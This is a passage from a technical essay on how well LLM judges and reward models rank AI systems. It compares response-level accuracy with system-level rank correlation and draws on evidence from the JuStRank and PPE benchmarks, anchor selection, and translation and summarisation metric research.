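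A reward model that ranks one set of systems well may not rank another set well, which was the open question about PPE's Spearman correlations. Four reward models appear in both PPE and JuStRank, so a small check is possible. In PPE, ArmoRM had the highest Spearman correlation of the four and OffsetBias the lowest. In JuStRank, with Bradley-Terry, OffsetBias has a tau of 0.765, about the same as ArmoRM's 0.763 and higher than both InternLM2 models, at about 0.71. Someone who had rejected OffsetBias because of its PPE correlation would therefore have rejected one of the better rankers in JuStRank. However, the comparison covers only four reward models, and the two benchmarks differ in their prompts as well as their systems.

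Gera and colleagues also compared their results with RewardBench accuracy for the judges that appear in both, and found that the more accurate judges were not always better at ranking systems. They caution that their LLM judges used a somewhat different prompt from RewardBench's, and that some newer reward models may have overfitted to RewardBench because their developers want to do well on it.

I would add a third problem that seems more serious. The two benchmarks use different prompts, responses and labels, and any of these differences could explain the mismatch, rather than the move from judging responses to ranking systems. JuStRank can't separate the two explanations because its Arena data contained the votes but not the prompts or responses, so nobody could compute a judge's accuracy on the same battles.

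Han and Kim measured both levels on the same battles, with judges from 2025 and 2026. At the response level they used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Kappa with individual votes | Kendall's tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
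| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The judges that agreed more often with individual votes also ranked the systems better. Five judges and nine systems are too few to establish a general pattern, but here a response-level test would have picked out the same two judges as the system-level test. Response-level tests can mislead, but it is less clear how often they do when both tests use the same data.

### The choice of anchor

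Comparing every pair of 63 systems on 500 prompts would take almost a million comparisons per judge. Comparing each system with one anchor takes about 31,000, which is why AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both use anchors. Ranking systems this way assumes that if A beats the anchor and the anchor beats B, then A should beat B.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the choice of anchor matters. Five LLM judges compared every pair of 22 systems on 750 prompts, about 866,000 comparisons in all. The paper uses these comparisons to work out the ranking each judge would have produced with each of the 22 systems in turn as the only anchor.

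The strongest and weakest systems generally made the worst anchors, and those in the middle made the best. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and Gemma 3 27B as the only anchor, the ranking had a tau of 0.957 with the ranking from all pairs. Tau fell to 0.818 when the anchor was OpenAI's o3, which the judge rated the strongest of the 22 systems. Against the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, tau was 0.581 for the best anchor and 0.324 for o3, which means that about 79% and 66% of pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking.

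o3 beat every other system on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If two systems both lose to the anchor on a prompt, their results on that prompt don't show which of them is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two systems if they get different verdicts against the anchor. Averaged over all pairs of systems, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor, and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share of any anchor.

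The choice of anchor affects how many prompts a benchmark needs. It takes 617 informative comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that one system is better when it wins 55% of them. With o3 as the anchor, 45% of comparisons are informative, so the benchmark needs about 1,370 prompts. With o3 Mini, it needs about 1,010. Arena-Hard-v2.0, the benchmark in the study, has 750.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest that the anchor matters about as much as the judge, but don't seem to support their conclusion that it often matters more. Depending on the judge, the gap between the best and worst anchor was 0.18 to 0.31 in tau with the human ranking, compared with 0.18 between the best and worst judge. But they tried 22 anchors and only five judges, and the gap between best and worst naturally grows with the number of options. The standard deviation, which is a fairer comparison, is about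 0.06 across anchors with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and about 0.07 across the five judges when they compare all pairs.

Comparing systems with a single anchor instead of comparing all pairs lowered DeepSeek-V3's tau with the human ranking only slightly, from 0.495 to an average of 0.480. Both values are far below those in JuStRank, perhaps because the 22 systems are closer in quality.

For two or three systems, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs, which requires no more comparisons than using an outside anchor. To compare a new training method with an existing one, they recommend using the newly trained model as the anchor. For a full leaderboard, they recommend choosing a mid-ranked system as the anchor after a trial on a few prompts. Estimates of how informative each anchor would be, based on ten prompts and eight systems, correlated above 0.91 with the full results.

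JuStRank used only GPT-4-0314 as an anchor, so the weak average for its anchor format might partly be due to that choice.

### Decisiveness and system bias

Besides the overall ranking, Gera and colleagues compared human win rates for 968 pairs of systems with the win rates that each judge produced.

Many judges exaggerate the differences. Where people prefer the stronger system in about 80% of battles, Llama-3.1-405B tends to prefer it in over 90%. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness. They measure it by fitting a curve to each judge's win rates,

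$$w_{\text{judge}}(a,b) \approx F\big(w_{\text{human}}(a,b);\,\alpha\big)$$

where $w(a,b)$ is the win rate of system $a$ over system $b$ and $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with both parameters equal to $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the judge reproduces the human win rates. Higher values push its win rates towards 0 and 1, and lower values pull them towards 0.5.

When $\alpha$ is a whole number, $F(w;\alpha)$ is the probability that a majority of $2\alpha - 1$ independent voters prefer a system, if each prefers it with probability $w$. A judge with $\alpha = 2$ therefore behaves like a majority vote of three voters and turns a win rate of 80% into 90%. A judge with $\alpha = 5$ behaves like a majority vote of nine and turns 80% into 98%. Among the judges in JuStRank, $\alpha$ ranges from 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B with token probabilities to 5.5 for GPT-4o with labels.

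Gera and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the judges' decisiveness. Arena votes come from many people with different tastes, which pulls human win rates towards 50%, so a judge that followed the typical preference would look decisive by comparison. Alternatively, judges may detect the style of strong systems and score it higher even where the response is no better. Decisiveness varies a lot between judges, which suggests that the cause is the judges' own biases, but Gera and colleagues say they can't be sure.

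Mathematics problems provide a cleaner test of the second explanation, because an answer is either right or wrong. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave LLM judges pairs of answers from different language models and asked whether both were right, neither was, or only one (and which). When only one answer was right, some judges identified it almost every time if it came from the much stronger model, but often less than 20% of the time if it came from the much weaker one. The judges reliably identified the better model on average, but using them to choose between answers did not reliably produce more correct answers. Favoring the stronger model's answers can therefore help a judge rank systems while making it worse at choosing responses.

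A decisive judge helps with ranking because it widens the gap between two systems, so the gap shows up with fewer prompts. But the judge can correctly identify the better system and still badly overstate how much better it is. In JuStRank, how closely a judge's win rates matched human win rates was only weakly related to how well it ranked the systems (a correlation of -0.19 between squared error and tau, with Bradley-Terry).

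System bias is how much a judge overrates or underrates one particular system. A decisive judge gives every strong system too high a win rate, so Gera and colleagues first correct for decisiveness and then average over opponents:

$$B_a = \mathbb{E}_{b}\Big[\,w_{\text{judge}}(a,b) - F\big(w_{\text{human}}(a,b);\,\alpha\big)\Big]$$

A positive $B_a$ means that the judge favours system $a$. The standard deviation of $B_a$ over all systems, $\delta$, summarises how prone a judge is to such bias. It ranges from 0.06 to 0.14, or six to fourteen percentage points of win rate.

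Most of the judges share some biases. Most strongly favour Athene-70B, a language model from the developers of the Athene reward models, and many rank it first. Judges also tend to underrate GPT-4-0613, which is 27th in the human ranking but has a median rank of 38th among the judges. Switching to another judge would probably not correct either error. Bias towards a judge's own responses was less consistent. Llama-3-70B overrated itself by 14 or 15 percentage points when it used numbers or labels, but GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Large showed no significant such bias in any format.

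Across the 48 judges, ranking quality (tau) has a correlation of 0.55 with decisiveness and -0.56 with $\delta$. These two traits are almost uncorrelated (-0.07), so together they account for about 58% of the variation in ranking quality.

Bias and poor ranking are linked partly by definition, because tau and $\delta$ both measure how far a judge departs from Chatbot Arena votes. A judge with large biases is therefore bound to misplace systems. $\delta$ helps to explain a poor ranking, but calculating it requires the human data that would reveal the poor ranking anyway.

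The link between decisiveness and tau may not hold for reward models. Among the eight reward models in JuStRank, the correlation between the two is -0.53, the opposite sign from the overall figure. The correlation between $\delta$ and tau strengthens to -0.88 (both calculated here from the published table). With only eight points, the negative sign for decisiveness could be due to chance. Even so, the overall pattern comes mainly from LLM judges, so it isn't a good reason to pick a reward model for its decisiveness.

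### Matching the test to the use

The principle behind JuStRank also implies that reward models for training need a response-level test. Gehrmann (2025) makes this argument in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, a position paper that compares reward models with the automatic metrics used for translation and summarisation. Researchers have long tested these metrics on both single segments of text and whole systems. Gehrmann points out that the two results don't always agree and concludes, like Frick and colleagues, that the test should match the use.

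He criticises reward-model benchmarks for reporting only accuracy and ignoring calibration, which is whether the size of a score difference reflects the size of the difference in quality. He thinks this may be one reason benchmark scores predict training results poorly. The argument is stronger for PPO, which uses the scores themselves, than for DPO as Frick and colleagues ran it, where the reward model was used only to rank the responses.

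Gehrmann also says that accuracy in RewardBench 2 is closer to a system-level test than a response-level one. That seems mistaken, because the reward model has to find the best of several responses to a prompt, and the benchmark doesn't score or rank systems. His complaint about calibration doesn't depend on how the test is classified, though.

A further objection is that a general benchmark may not suit any particular developer. For example, organisations differ on what a model should refuse. A reward model has to reflect the policy of the organisation that uses it, and a public benchmark can't test whether it does.

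Gehrmann also thinks people who build reward-model benchmarks overlook existing metrics. He tested CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, on the hard translation pairs of a multilingual reward-model benchmark. It picked the better translation 86% of the time from English into Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, and 68% of the time from English into German, one point behind the best LLM. But on translations into English it scored only 59%, while GPT-4o scored 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. An old, specialised metric is worth including as a baseline, though it would not have replaced the LLM judges.

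## The case against relying on rank correlation

A judge can do well on a system-level test and still be of little use, because the systems in the test often differ far more than those developers need to compare. A leaderboard may include both a frontier model and a small model from two years earlier, but a developer usually wants to know whether the new version of a model is better than the last one. A judge that gets the obvious comparisons right and guesses on the close ones can have a very high correlation with the human ranking.

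### A judge that guesses

As a hypothetical example, suppose people rank 20 systems, which fall into four tiers of five. A judge always puts the tiers in the right order but orders the systems within each tier at random.

The 20 systems form 190 pairs, and 150 of these contain systems from different tiers. The judge orders all 150 correctly and gets half of the other 40 right on average, so its expected tau is (170 - 20)/190 = 0.79. For Spearman, randomly ordering the five systems in a tier gives squared rank differences that sum to 20 on average. The expected sum across the four tiers is therefore 80, and the expected correlation is 1 - (6 × 80)/(20 × 399) = 0.94.

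The same judge would have an expected correlation of zero on a test that contained only one of the tiers. A judge that reversed the order within every tier would get every close comparison wrong but still have a Spearman correlation of 0.88 on all 20 systems.

For $n$ systems in equal tiers of $m$, the expected values are

$$\mathbb{E}[\rho] = 1 - \frac{m^2-1}{n^2-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\tau] = 1 - \frac{m-1}{n-1}$$

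| What the judge can tell apart (20 systems) | Expected Spearman | Expected tau | Expected wrong pairs, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tiers of ten | 0.75 | 0.53 | 45 |
| Four tiers of five | 0.94 | 0.79 | 20 |
| Five tiers of four | 0.96 | 0.84 | 15 |
| Ten tiers of two | 0.99 | 0.95 | 5 |

Spearman is higher than tau throughout because a system that stays within its tier can't move far, and Spearman squares the rank differences, which gives small ones little weight. The number of wrong pairs is easier to interpret than either coefficient. On 20 systems, a tau of 0.905 means that 9 of the 190 pairs are in the wrong order. Even with a tau this high, the judge would have got only 78% of the 40 closest pairs right if all nine errors were among them.

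The Skywork reward model had a Spearman correlation of 0.955 in PPE, yet it put 15 pairs in the wrong order. A judge that recognises five tiers and guesses the order within them would get the same number wrong on average. The correlation doesn't show whether Skywork was also guessing.

### Outliers and small samples

Machine translation researchers debated this years before anyone used LLM judges. Thompson and colleagues report that WMT scored automatic metrics at the system level with Spearman correlation from 2007 to 2013, then switched to Pearson in 2014 because Spearman ignores how far apart two systems are in quality. Many translation systems had nearly equal human scores, and a metric that ordered them differently than humans did was penalized as much as if the gap had been large.

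WMT's organisers worried that Spearman penalises errors on close pairs too heavily, whereas the tier example suggests that it penalises them too lightly. Which is right depends on the human ranking. If the differences within a tier are real, a correlation of 0.94 makes the judge look better than it is. If they are only noise in the human ratings, the judge loses 0.06 for failing to reproduce that noise.

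Pearson correlation accounts for the size of the differences, but a single very bad system can dominate it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, looked for such outliers in the WMT 2019 data. They divided the distance between each system's human score and the median by a robust estimate of the spread, and removed systems for which the result exceeded 2.5.

Two of the 22 English-to-German translation systems were outliers. Without them, the correlation of BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, fell from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation of YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the source text, fell from 0.92 to -0.01. Its scores apparently separated the worst systems from the rest but were no guide to the quality of the rest. Outliers can also have the opposite effect. Most metrics scored one poor Gujarati-to-English system too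 high, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

Spearman is much less vulnerable to this problem, since the worst system is only one place below the next, however bad it is. If a metric put two outliers last and ordered the other 20 systems at random, its expected Spearman correlation would be only 0.25. Spearman therefore protects against a few outliers, but not against a test set in which most pairs are easy.

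Correlation can be unreliable with only a few systems. Mathur and colleagues computed it for groups of four neighbouring systems in German-to-English translation. BLEU's correlation with the human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and -1 for those ranked first to fourth, although the two groups had three systems in common.

Earlier work concluded from such figures that metrics fail on the best systems. Mathur and colleagues think the systems' similarity explains the figures better, because correlations are unstable in any small group of similar systems, good or bad. Even with 20 systems, a Spearman correlation of 0.94 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.98, if the systems are a random sample of those that matter.

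### Pairwise accuracy on systems

In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) scored each metric by pairwise accuracy instead of correlation, because the usual decision is between two systems. Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as people do.

Their data came from Microsoft's own evaluations between 2018 and 2021, which covered 4,380 systems and 2.3 million human ratings. Most evaluations compared two to four systems on about 500 sentences. Many pairs consisted of the company's current model and a candidate to replace it, and a leaderboard correlation tends not to show how useful a metric is for choosing between two such models.

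The table compares BLEU with COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Pairs of systems | Number of pairs | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| Human difference significant at 0.05 | 1,717 | 96.5% | 88.2% |
| Significant at 0.001 | 1,176 | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| Significant at 0.05 but not at 0.001 | 541 | 90.6% | 74.3% |
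| Not significant | 1,627 | 70% | 60% |

BLEU's accuracy on the significant pairs looks respectable overall, but it is much lower where the human evidence is weaker. BLEU picked the wrong system about one time in twenty when people clearly preferred one, and about one time in four when the preference was significant but less clear.

Nearly half the pairs showed no significant difference, and accuracy on those pairs is hard to interpret. COMET still agreed with the human scores on 70% of them, so many of the differences were probably real but too small to detect with 500 sentences.

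WMT adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021, which brought its test closer to how people use metrics. This could not have solved the problem of easy pairs, because pairwise accuracy is a rescaled Kendall's tau. The judge that guesses within four tiers has an expected pairwise accuracy of 89%. Kocmi and colleagues' test was more realistic because of the pairs they chose. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) also uses pairwise accuracy, on a larger proprietary dataset, and relates it to the gap between two systems' metric scores, which is often the only evidence a developer has.

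### Close pairs in summarisation

The usual metric in summarisation research is ROUGE, which measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) surveyed recent papers and found that new systems beat earlier ones by an average of 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which compares single words. The systems used to test ROUGE were much further apart. In one of the two datasets it examined, ROUGE scores formed low, medium and high groups about five points apart, like the tiers in the example above.

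They therefore recalculated tau on only those pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by at most 0.5.

| Dataset | Systems | Tau, all pairs | Tau, pairs within 0.5 ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 16 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 25 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

For a typical published improvement, ROUGE agreed with people about as often as chance. BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words' neural representations, also did worse on close pairs, with a tau of 0.77 on all SummEval pairs but 0.42 on the closest fifth.

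These estimates are rough. The closest fifth of the SummEval pairs is only 24 pairs, so a tau of 0.08 means about 13 were ordered correctly and 11 incorrectly. Even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't, the 95% interval would run from about -0.3 to 0.5. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that there are few close pairs and perhaps too few human ratings to order them reliably. Even on the full set of SummEval systems, the interval for ROUGE-2 ran from -0.09 to 0.84. Scoring each system on all 11,490 test documents, instead of the 100 that people had rated, narrowed the metrics' intervals by an average of 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm.

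The result also depends on how the study selected pairs. It kept pairs with similar metric scores, and even a good metric will be least reliable when its scores barely differ. This is still the right selection for someone who has two ROUGE scores and no human ratings. Testing whether a metric can detect small differences that people do perceive requires selecting pairs by the gap in human ratings instead.

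### Noise in the human ranking

A metric might also disagree with people on close pairs because the human ratings are wrong. At WMT in 2020, an initial human evaluation disagreed with most metrics about which of two systems was better, and a second human evaluation agreed with the metrics. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, use this case to explain how a biased metric can be more accurate than unbiased people. An average of a few hundred human ratings varies a lot from one sample to the next, while a metric's average varies little. If two systems are close, the variation in the human ratings can cause more errors than the metric's bias.

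Noise in human ratings limits the rank correlation a metric can reach. By an estimate from resampling the ratings for 1,324 pairs of WMT systems, a metric that always identified the truly better system would still disagree with the human labels on 4.7% of pairs, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.91. A second set of human ratings of the same size would disagree on 6.5%. A tau of 1 is not a realistic target on data like these, although the highest achievable value will differ for a ranking such as Chatbot Arena's, which uses far more votes.

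However, noise explains only a small part of the metrics' errors. BLEU disagreed with the human labels on 14.1% of pairs, and Wei and Jia estimate that it would still be wrong on 12.7% with unlimited ratings and test sentences. For ROUGE on summaries, the figures are 29.6% and 29.4%.

Soft pairwise accuracy, the refinement that Thompson and colleagues proposed, takes uncertainty on both sides into account. For each pair of systems $i$ and $j$, they repeatedly shuffle at random which system each translation belongs to and count how often the shuffled data give system $i$ at least as large a lead as the real data do. The resulting p-value is near 0 if $i$ is clearly better, near 1 if $j$ is, and near 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable. They calculate one p-value from the human ratings, $p^h_{ij}$, and one from the metric, $p^m_{ij}$. For $N$ systems,

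$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(1 - \big|p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}\big|\Big)$$

Suppose the judge in the tier example can't distinguish systems within a tier, so its p-values for those pairs are all 0.5. If people can't distinguish them either, the judge gets full credit and scores 1. If people clearly prefer one system in each of those 40 pairs, the judge gets half credit for them and scores 0.89. The measure separates a judge that misses real differences from one that correctly reports a tie, which neither tau nor Spearman can do. But 0.89 is still a high score for a judge that can't rank similar systems, because the 150 easy pairs dominate this average too.

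In tests on six language pairs, Thompson and colleagues found 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics with soft pairwise accuracy than with ordinary pairwise accuracy. The soft version's ranking of metrics also changed less when they left out some of the translation systems. WMT made soft pairwise accuracy its official system-level measure in 2024 and used it again in 2025. For single segments, where ties are common, the 2025 task used a pairwise accuracy that gives credit for correctly predicted ties. Ties hardly matter for systems, because two averages over many translations are rarely equal (*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One*, 2025).

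Even with current judges, results still depend on whether the test compares whole systems or single segments. Lavie and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large LLMs did well at ranking systems, but older metrics that use a reference translation beat them on single segments.

### Language models of similar quality

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, applied the same kind of test to LLM judges. They had 12 LLMs judge 18 systems and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. The table shows some of their results on Arena-Hard prompts. The last column is calculated from tau and the 153 pairs that 18 systems form.

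| Judge | Method | Spearman | Tau | Wrong pairs, of 153 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Scores, averaged | 0.963 | 0.869 | 10 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Pairwise | 0.938 | 0.843 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Pairwise | 0.934 | 0.817 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | Pairwise | 0.944 | 0.804 | 15 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Pairwise | 0.744 | 0.595 | 31 |

With pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o has a higher Spearman correlation than GPT-4-turbo but orders three more pairs incorrectly. Its errors must displace systems by fewer ranks. Someone choosing by Spearman would pick the judge that more often misidentifies the better of two systems, although a three-pair difference could easily be due to chance.

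To test the judges on similar systems, Gao and colleagues calculated tau only for pairs whose Arena ratings differ by less than a threshold, which they gradually lowered. They excluded pairs with overlapping 95% confidence intervals so that uncertainty in the human ranking would not count against the judge. As the threshold fell, almost every judge's tau fell sharply. With GPT-4o as the judge and prompts from AlpacaEval, tau dropped by 0.25 once the ratings differed by only about 40 points, which means the share of pairs in the right order fell by about 12 percentage points.

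When two systems are 40 Arena points apart, people prefer the better one in about 56% of battles. The largest improvement in Frick and colleagues' training experiment was about that size, with the best reward model adding 38 points. A developer who relies on a judge to check whether training has worked therefore needs it to detect the kind of difference that judges are worst at detecting.

A judge's Spearman correlation also depends on the choice of prompts. With the same 18 systems and the same human ranking, Qwen2.5-72B had a correlation of 0.486 on AlpacaEval prompts and 0.841 on Arena-Hard prompts, which moved it from eighth to fourth place among the 12 judges. Gao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings of judges, but the correlation calculated from their published ranks is 0.90.

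None of this makes response-level accuracy a better guide to ranking language models. Gao and colleagues also used AlpacaFarm, a dataset that records human preferences between responses and the system that wrote each one. They ranked the judges by accuracy on these responses, and again by how well each judge's combined verdicts reproduced the human ranking of systems. The two rankings differed substantially, although the prompts, systems and human votes were the same. This supports Gera and colleagues' claim that accuracy can mislead, but Han and Kim's five judges were in a similar order on both measures.

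Gao and colleagues also found that the judges' system-level ranking on AlpacaFarm was very similar to their ranking against Chatbot Arena, even though the prompts and systems were different. This suggests that a judge that ranks one group of systems well will also rank another group well, which is some of the missing evidence for using Spearman in evaluation. But the 12 judges vary widely, with Spearman correlations on AlpacaEval prompts running from -0.13 for Llama-2-7B to 0.91 for GPT-4-turbo. Two tests can easily both rank GPT-4-turbo above Llama-2-7B and still differ on which of the top three judges is best.

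*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) gives the same warning about judges that rate search results. Information retrieval researchers usually test a judge on dozens of search systems of very different quality, while practitioners compare a few good systems or small variations of one. Balog and colleagues built six artificial search systems from human relevance labels, one with the best possible ordering and five with deliberate errors. According to the human labels, all 15 pairwise differences were statistically significant. Gemini 1.5 Pro put 12 of the 15 pairs in the right order on one set of queries and 14 on another.

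When Balog and colleagues added eight real search systems, the judge's tau fell from 0.600 to 0.077 on the first set of queries and from 0.867 to 0.143 on the second. It fell because the judge strongly favoured search systems that themselves used language models, though they warn that adding varied systems can also inflate a correlation. The same judge can thus look fairly good or almost useless depending on which systems are tested. It also missed a difference between two real systems that was highly significant by the human labels, and found a significant difference between two others where the human labels showed none.

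### When a correlation is enough

The objection is much weaker when the systems in the test resemble the ones the judge will have to rank. A public leaderboard includes both weak and strong systems, so its judge has to order easy pairs as well as hard ones. The judge that recognises four tiers is useful for that purpose because it orders 89% of pairs correctly and never places a system more than four ranks from its correct position. A single correlation conveys most of this. Correlation is also a fair way to compare two judges on the same systems, if their correlations differ by more than a few swapped pairs could produce.

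Deutsch and colleagues also defend imperfect metrics. They argue that a field that keeps choosing systems with higher scores will sometimes choose the worse one, but quality should still improve over many choices if the metric is right more often than not. This is less reassuring for a developer who has to make one decision than for a research community.

They recommend publishing correlations for pairs with small score differences alongside the usual figure, and Gao and colleagues' thresholded tau does the same for human ratings. Both can be computed from a benchmark's existing data. However, close pairs are few and need the most human votes to determine which system is better. Wei and Jia calculate that comparing very similar systems requires a prohibitive number of ratings, even if every annotator scores each response perfectly.

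## Whether a judge's errors cancel out over many responses

Comparing similar systems takes many ratings, which a judge can supply cheaply. If its errors fall evenly on both systems, they cancel out over enough responses, and even an inaccurate judge will put the two in the right order, but extra responses don't help if the errors mostly hurt one system. Accuracy can therefore replace a ranking test only when the judge makes very few errors or there is reason to think they cancel out.

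### Two hypothetical judges

Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 60% of comparisons.

System A wins 60% of the human votes against system B. One judge agrees with each vote 60% of the time, whichever system won. It picks A in 60% of the comparisons that A won and 40% of those that B won, so it gives A a win rate of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. A is still ahead, but its margin over 50% has shrunk from ten points to two. It takes about 1,700 comparisons for this judge to have a 95% chance of putting A first, compared with about 65 for human votes.

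In general, if a judge has accuracy $a$ and errs equally often whichever system people prefer, then

$$w_{\text{judge}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a - 1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $w$ is A's win rate among people. Any accuracy above 50% preserves the order. The cost is a larger sample, which grows roughly with $1/(2a-1)^2$. An accuracy of 75% requires about four times as many comparisons as human votes do, and an accuracy of 60% about 25 times as many.

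The other judge is always right when people prefer B, but only 80% right when they prefer A. Its accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 88%, far higher than the first judge's. But it gives A a win rate of only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, so it wrongly favors B. More data makes it more likely to rank the two incorrectly, because its chance of putting A first by luck falls from about one in three with 100 comparisons to about one in twenty with 1,700.

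### When accuracy guarantees the right order

Let $e_A$ be the share of all comparisons in which people prefer A and the judge picks B, and $e_B$ the share in which the reverse happens. Then

$$w_{\text{judge}} = w - e_A + e_B$$

If people prefer A overall, the judge puts A first as long as $e_A - e_B < w - \tfrac{1}{2}$. The order depends on the difference between the two kinds of error, whereas accuracy gives only their sum, $e = e_A + e_B$. In the worst case every error goes against A, and the difference equals the sum. Accuracy therefore guarantees the right order only if

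$$e < w - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

that is, if the error rate is smaller than the distance between the win rate and one half. The second judge fails this test because its error rate is 12% and A's margin is 10%. A win rate of 60% requires an accuracy above 90%, and a win rate of 52% requires an accuracy above 98%.

No proxy in PPE comes close to that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an accuracy of 67.3%, is guaranteed to order a pair of systems correctly only if people prefer the better one more than 82.7% of the time. It still ordered 179 of 190 pairs correctly, so many of its errors must have cancelled out.

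Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, derive the same limit for systems that a judge scores one at a time. If the judge's scores agree with the true ones at a rate $r$, its average score for a system can be too high or too low by as much as $1 - r$. The judge is therefore guaranteed to rank two systems correctly only if their true scores differ by more than $2(1 - r)$. In a head-to-head comparison, the two win rates differ by $2(w - \tfrac{1}{2})$, which gives the rule above. Leading systems often differ by only a few percentage points, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that a judge would need to agree with the true scores more than 99% of the time on every system.

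They also show how a ranking can be reversed. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. Systems X and Y both get those 80 questions right. X also gets 5 of the other 20 right, and Y gets 15 of them, so their true scores are 85 and 95. But on the 20 questions the judge got wrong, correct answers count as wrong and wrong answers count as correct, so X scores 80 + 15 = 95 and Y scores 80 + 5 = 85.

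This assumes that systems are right wherever the judge is right, which is extreme. The effect was smaller with real systems, but still large. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the order of the top ten systems changed a lot, although 79% of the key was correct.

### Splitting a score in two

The reverse can also happen, with a proxy that ranks systems perfectly but is useless for training. To see how, split the quality of a response into the average quality of the system that wrote it, $\mu_s$, and the response's own deviation from that average, $u$. The proxy's score splits in the same way:

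$$\text{quality} = \mu_s + u, \qquad \text{score} = m_s + v$$

When a proxy's scores are averaged over many responses, $v$ averages out and $m_s$ remains. A system-level Spearman correlation therefore compares $m_s$ with $\mu_s$. In best-of-N sampling, all the responses come from one system, so $m_s$ is the same for each and only the match between $v$ and $u$ matters. Accuracy on responses from different systems depends on both $m_s$ and $v$.

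One proxy gives every response its system's average quality, so that $m_s = \mu_s$ and $v = 0$. It ranks systems perfectly, but it can't choose between two responses from the same system. A second proxy scores only how far a response is above or below its system's average, so that $m_s = 0$ and $v = u$. It always chooses correctly among one system's responses, but it can't rank systems. The table shows how the two would do if people preferred A to B in 60% of comparisons.

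| Score given to a response | Accuracy, A against B | A's win rate | Accuracy within one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its author's average quality | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| Its deviation from that average | 90% | 50% | 100% |

The 90% figure assumes that the deviations vary symmetrically. Without A's higher average, each system would win half the comparisons, so A wins 10% of them only because of that higher average. The second proxy gets exactly those 10% wrong, which cancels A's whole margin.

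For a general win rate $w$, the first proxy's accuracy is $w$ and the second's is $1.5 - w$, so the two are equal at a win rate of 75%. Accuracy mostly rewards telling good responses from bad ones by the same system when the win rate is below 75%, and recognising which system wrote the response when it is above.

This may explain why accuracy on PPE's battles predicted the result of training to some extent, even though the two responses in a battle always come from different systems. It also suggests that a developer who uses accuracy to choose a reward model for training should measure it on responses from one system, or from systems of similar quality. The larger Skywork model resembles the first proxy in its low accuracy and high Spearman correlation, but PPE's results can't show whether it works the same way.

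When a judge ranks systems, the errors that remain after averaging are the differences between $m_s$ and $\mu_s$. If the judge overrates every system by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Only differences in bias between systems can change the order, which is why JuStRank measures bias for each system separately.

### How much error remains after averaging

As with BLEU, most of the mistakes that other translation metrics make would remain even with unlimited test sentences and human ratings. Wei and Jia estimate that BERTScore's error rate on pairs of systems would fall only from 10.2% to 8.6%, and that the error rate of chrF, which compares sequences of characters, would fall from 12.4% to 10.5%. Random errors had therefore mostly cancelled out at WMT's test size, and most of the remaining mistakes came from bias.

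Even so, BERTScore chose the better system about as often as 600 human ratings per system did, or 300 ratings from a hypothetical annotator who scores every translation perfectly. In that comparison, the average human rating is correct by definition. Wei and Jia point out that professional linguists score translations differently from the crowdworkers who supplied many of these ratings, so a metric that is biased relative to one group's ratings may be less biased relative to the other's.

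### Correcting a biased judge

A small set of human votes can remove a judge's bias. The judge scores $N$ responses from a system, people score another $n$, and the judge scores those too, which shows how far its average is off. In prediction-powered inference, the method that Dorner and colleagues study, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right)$$

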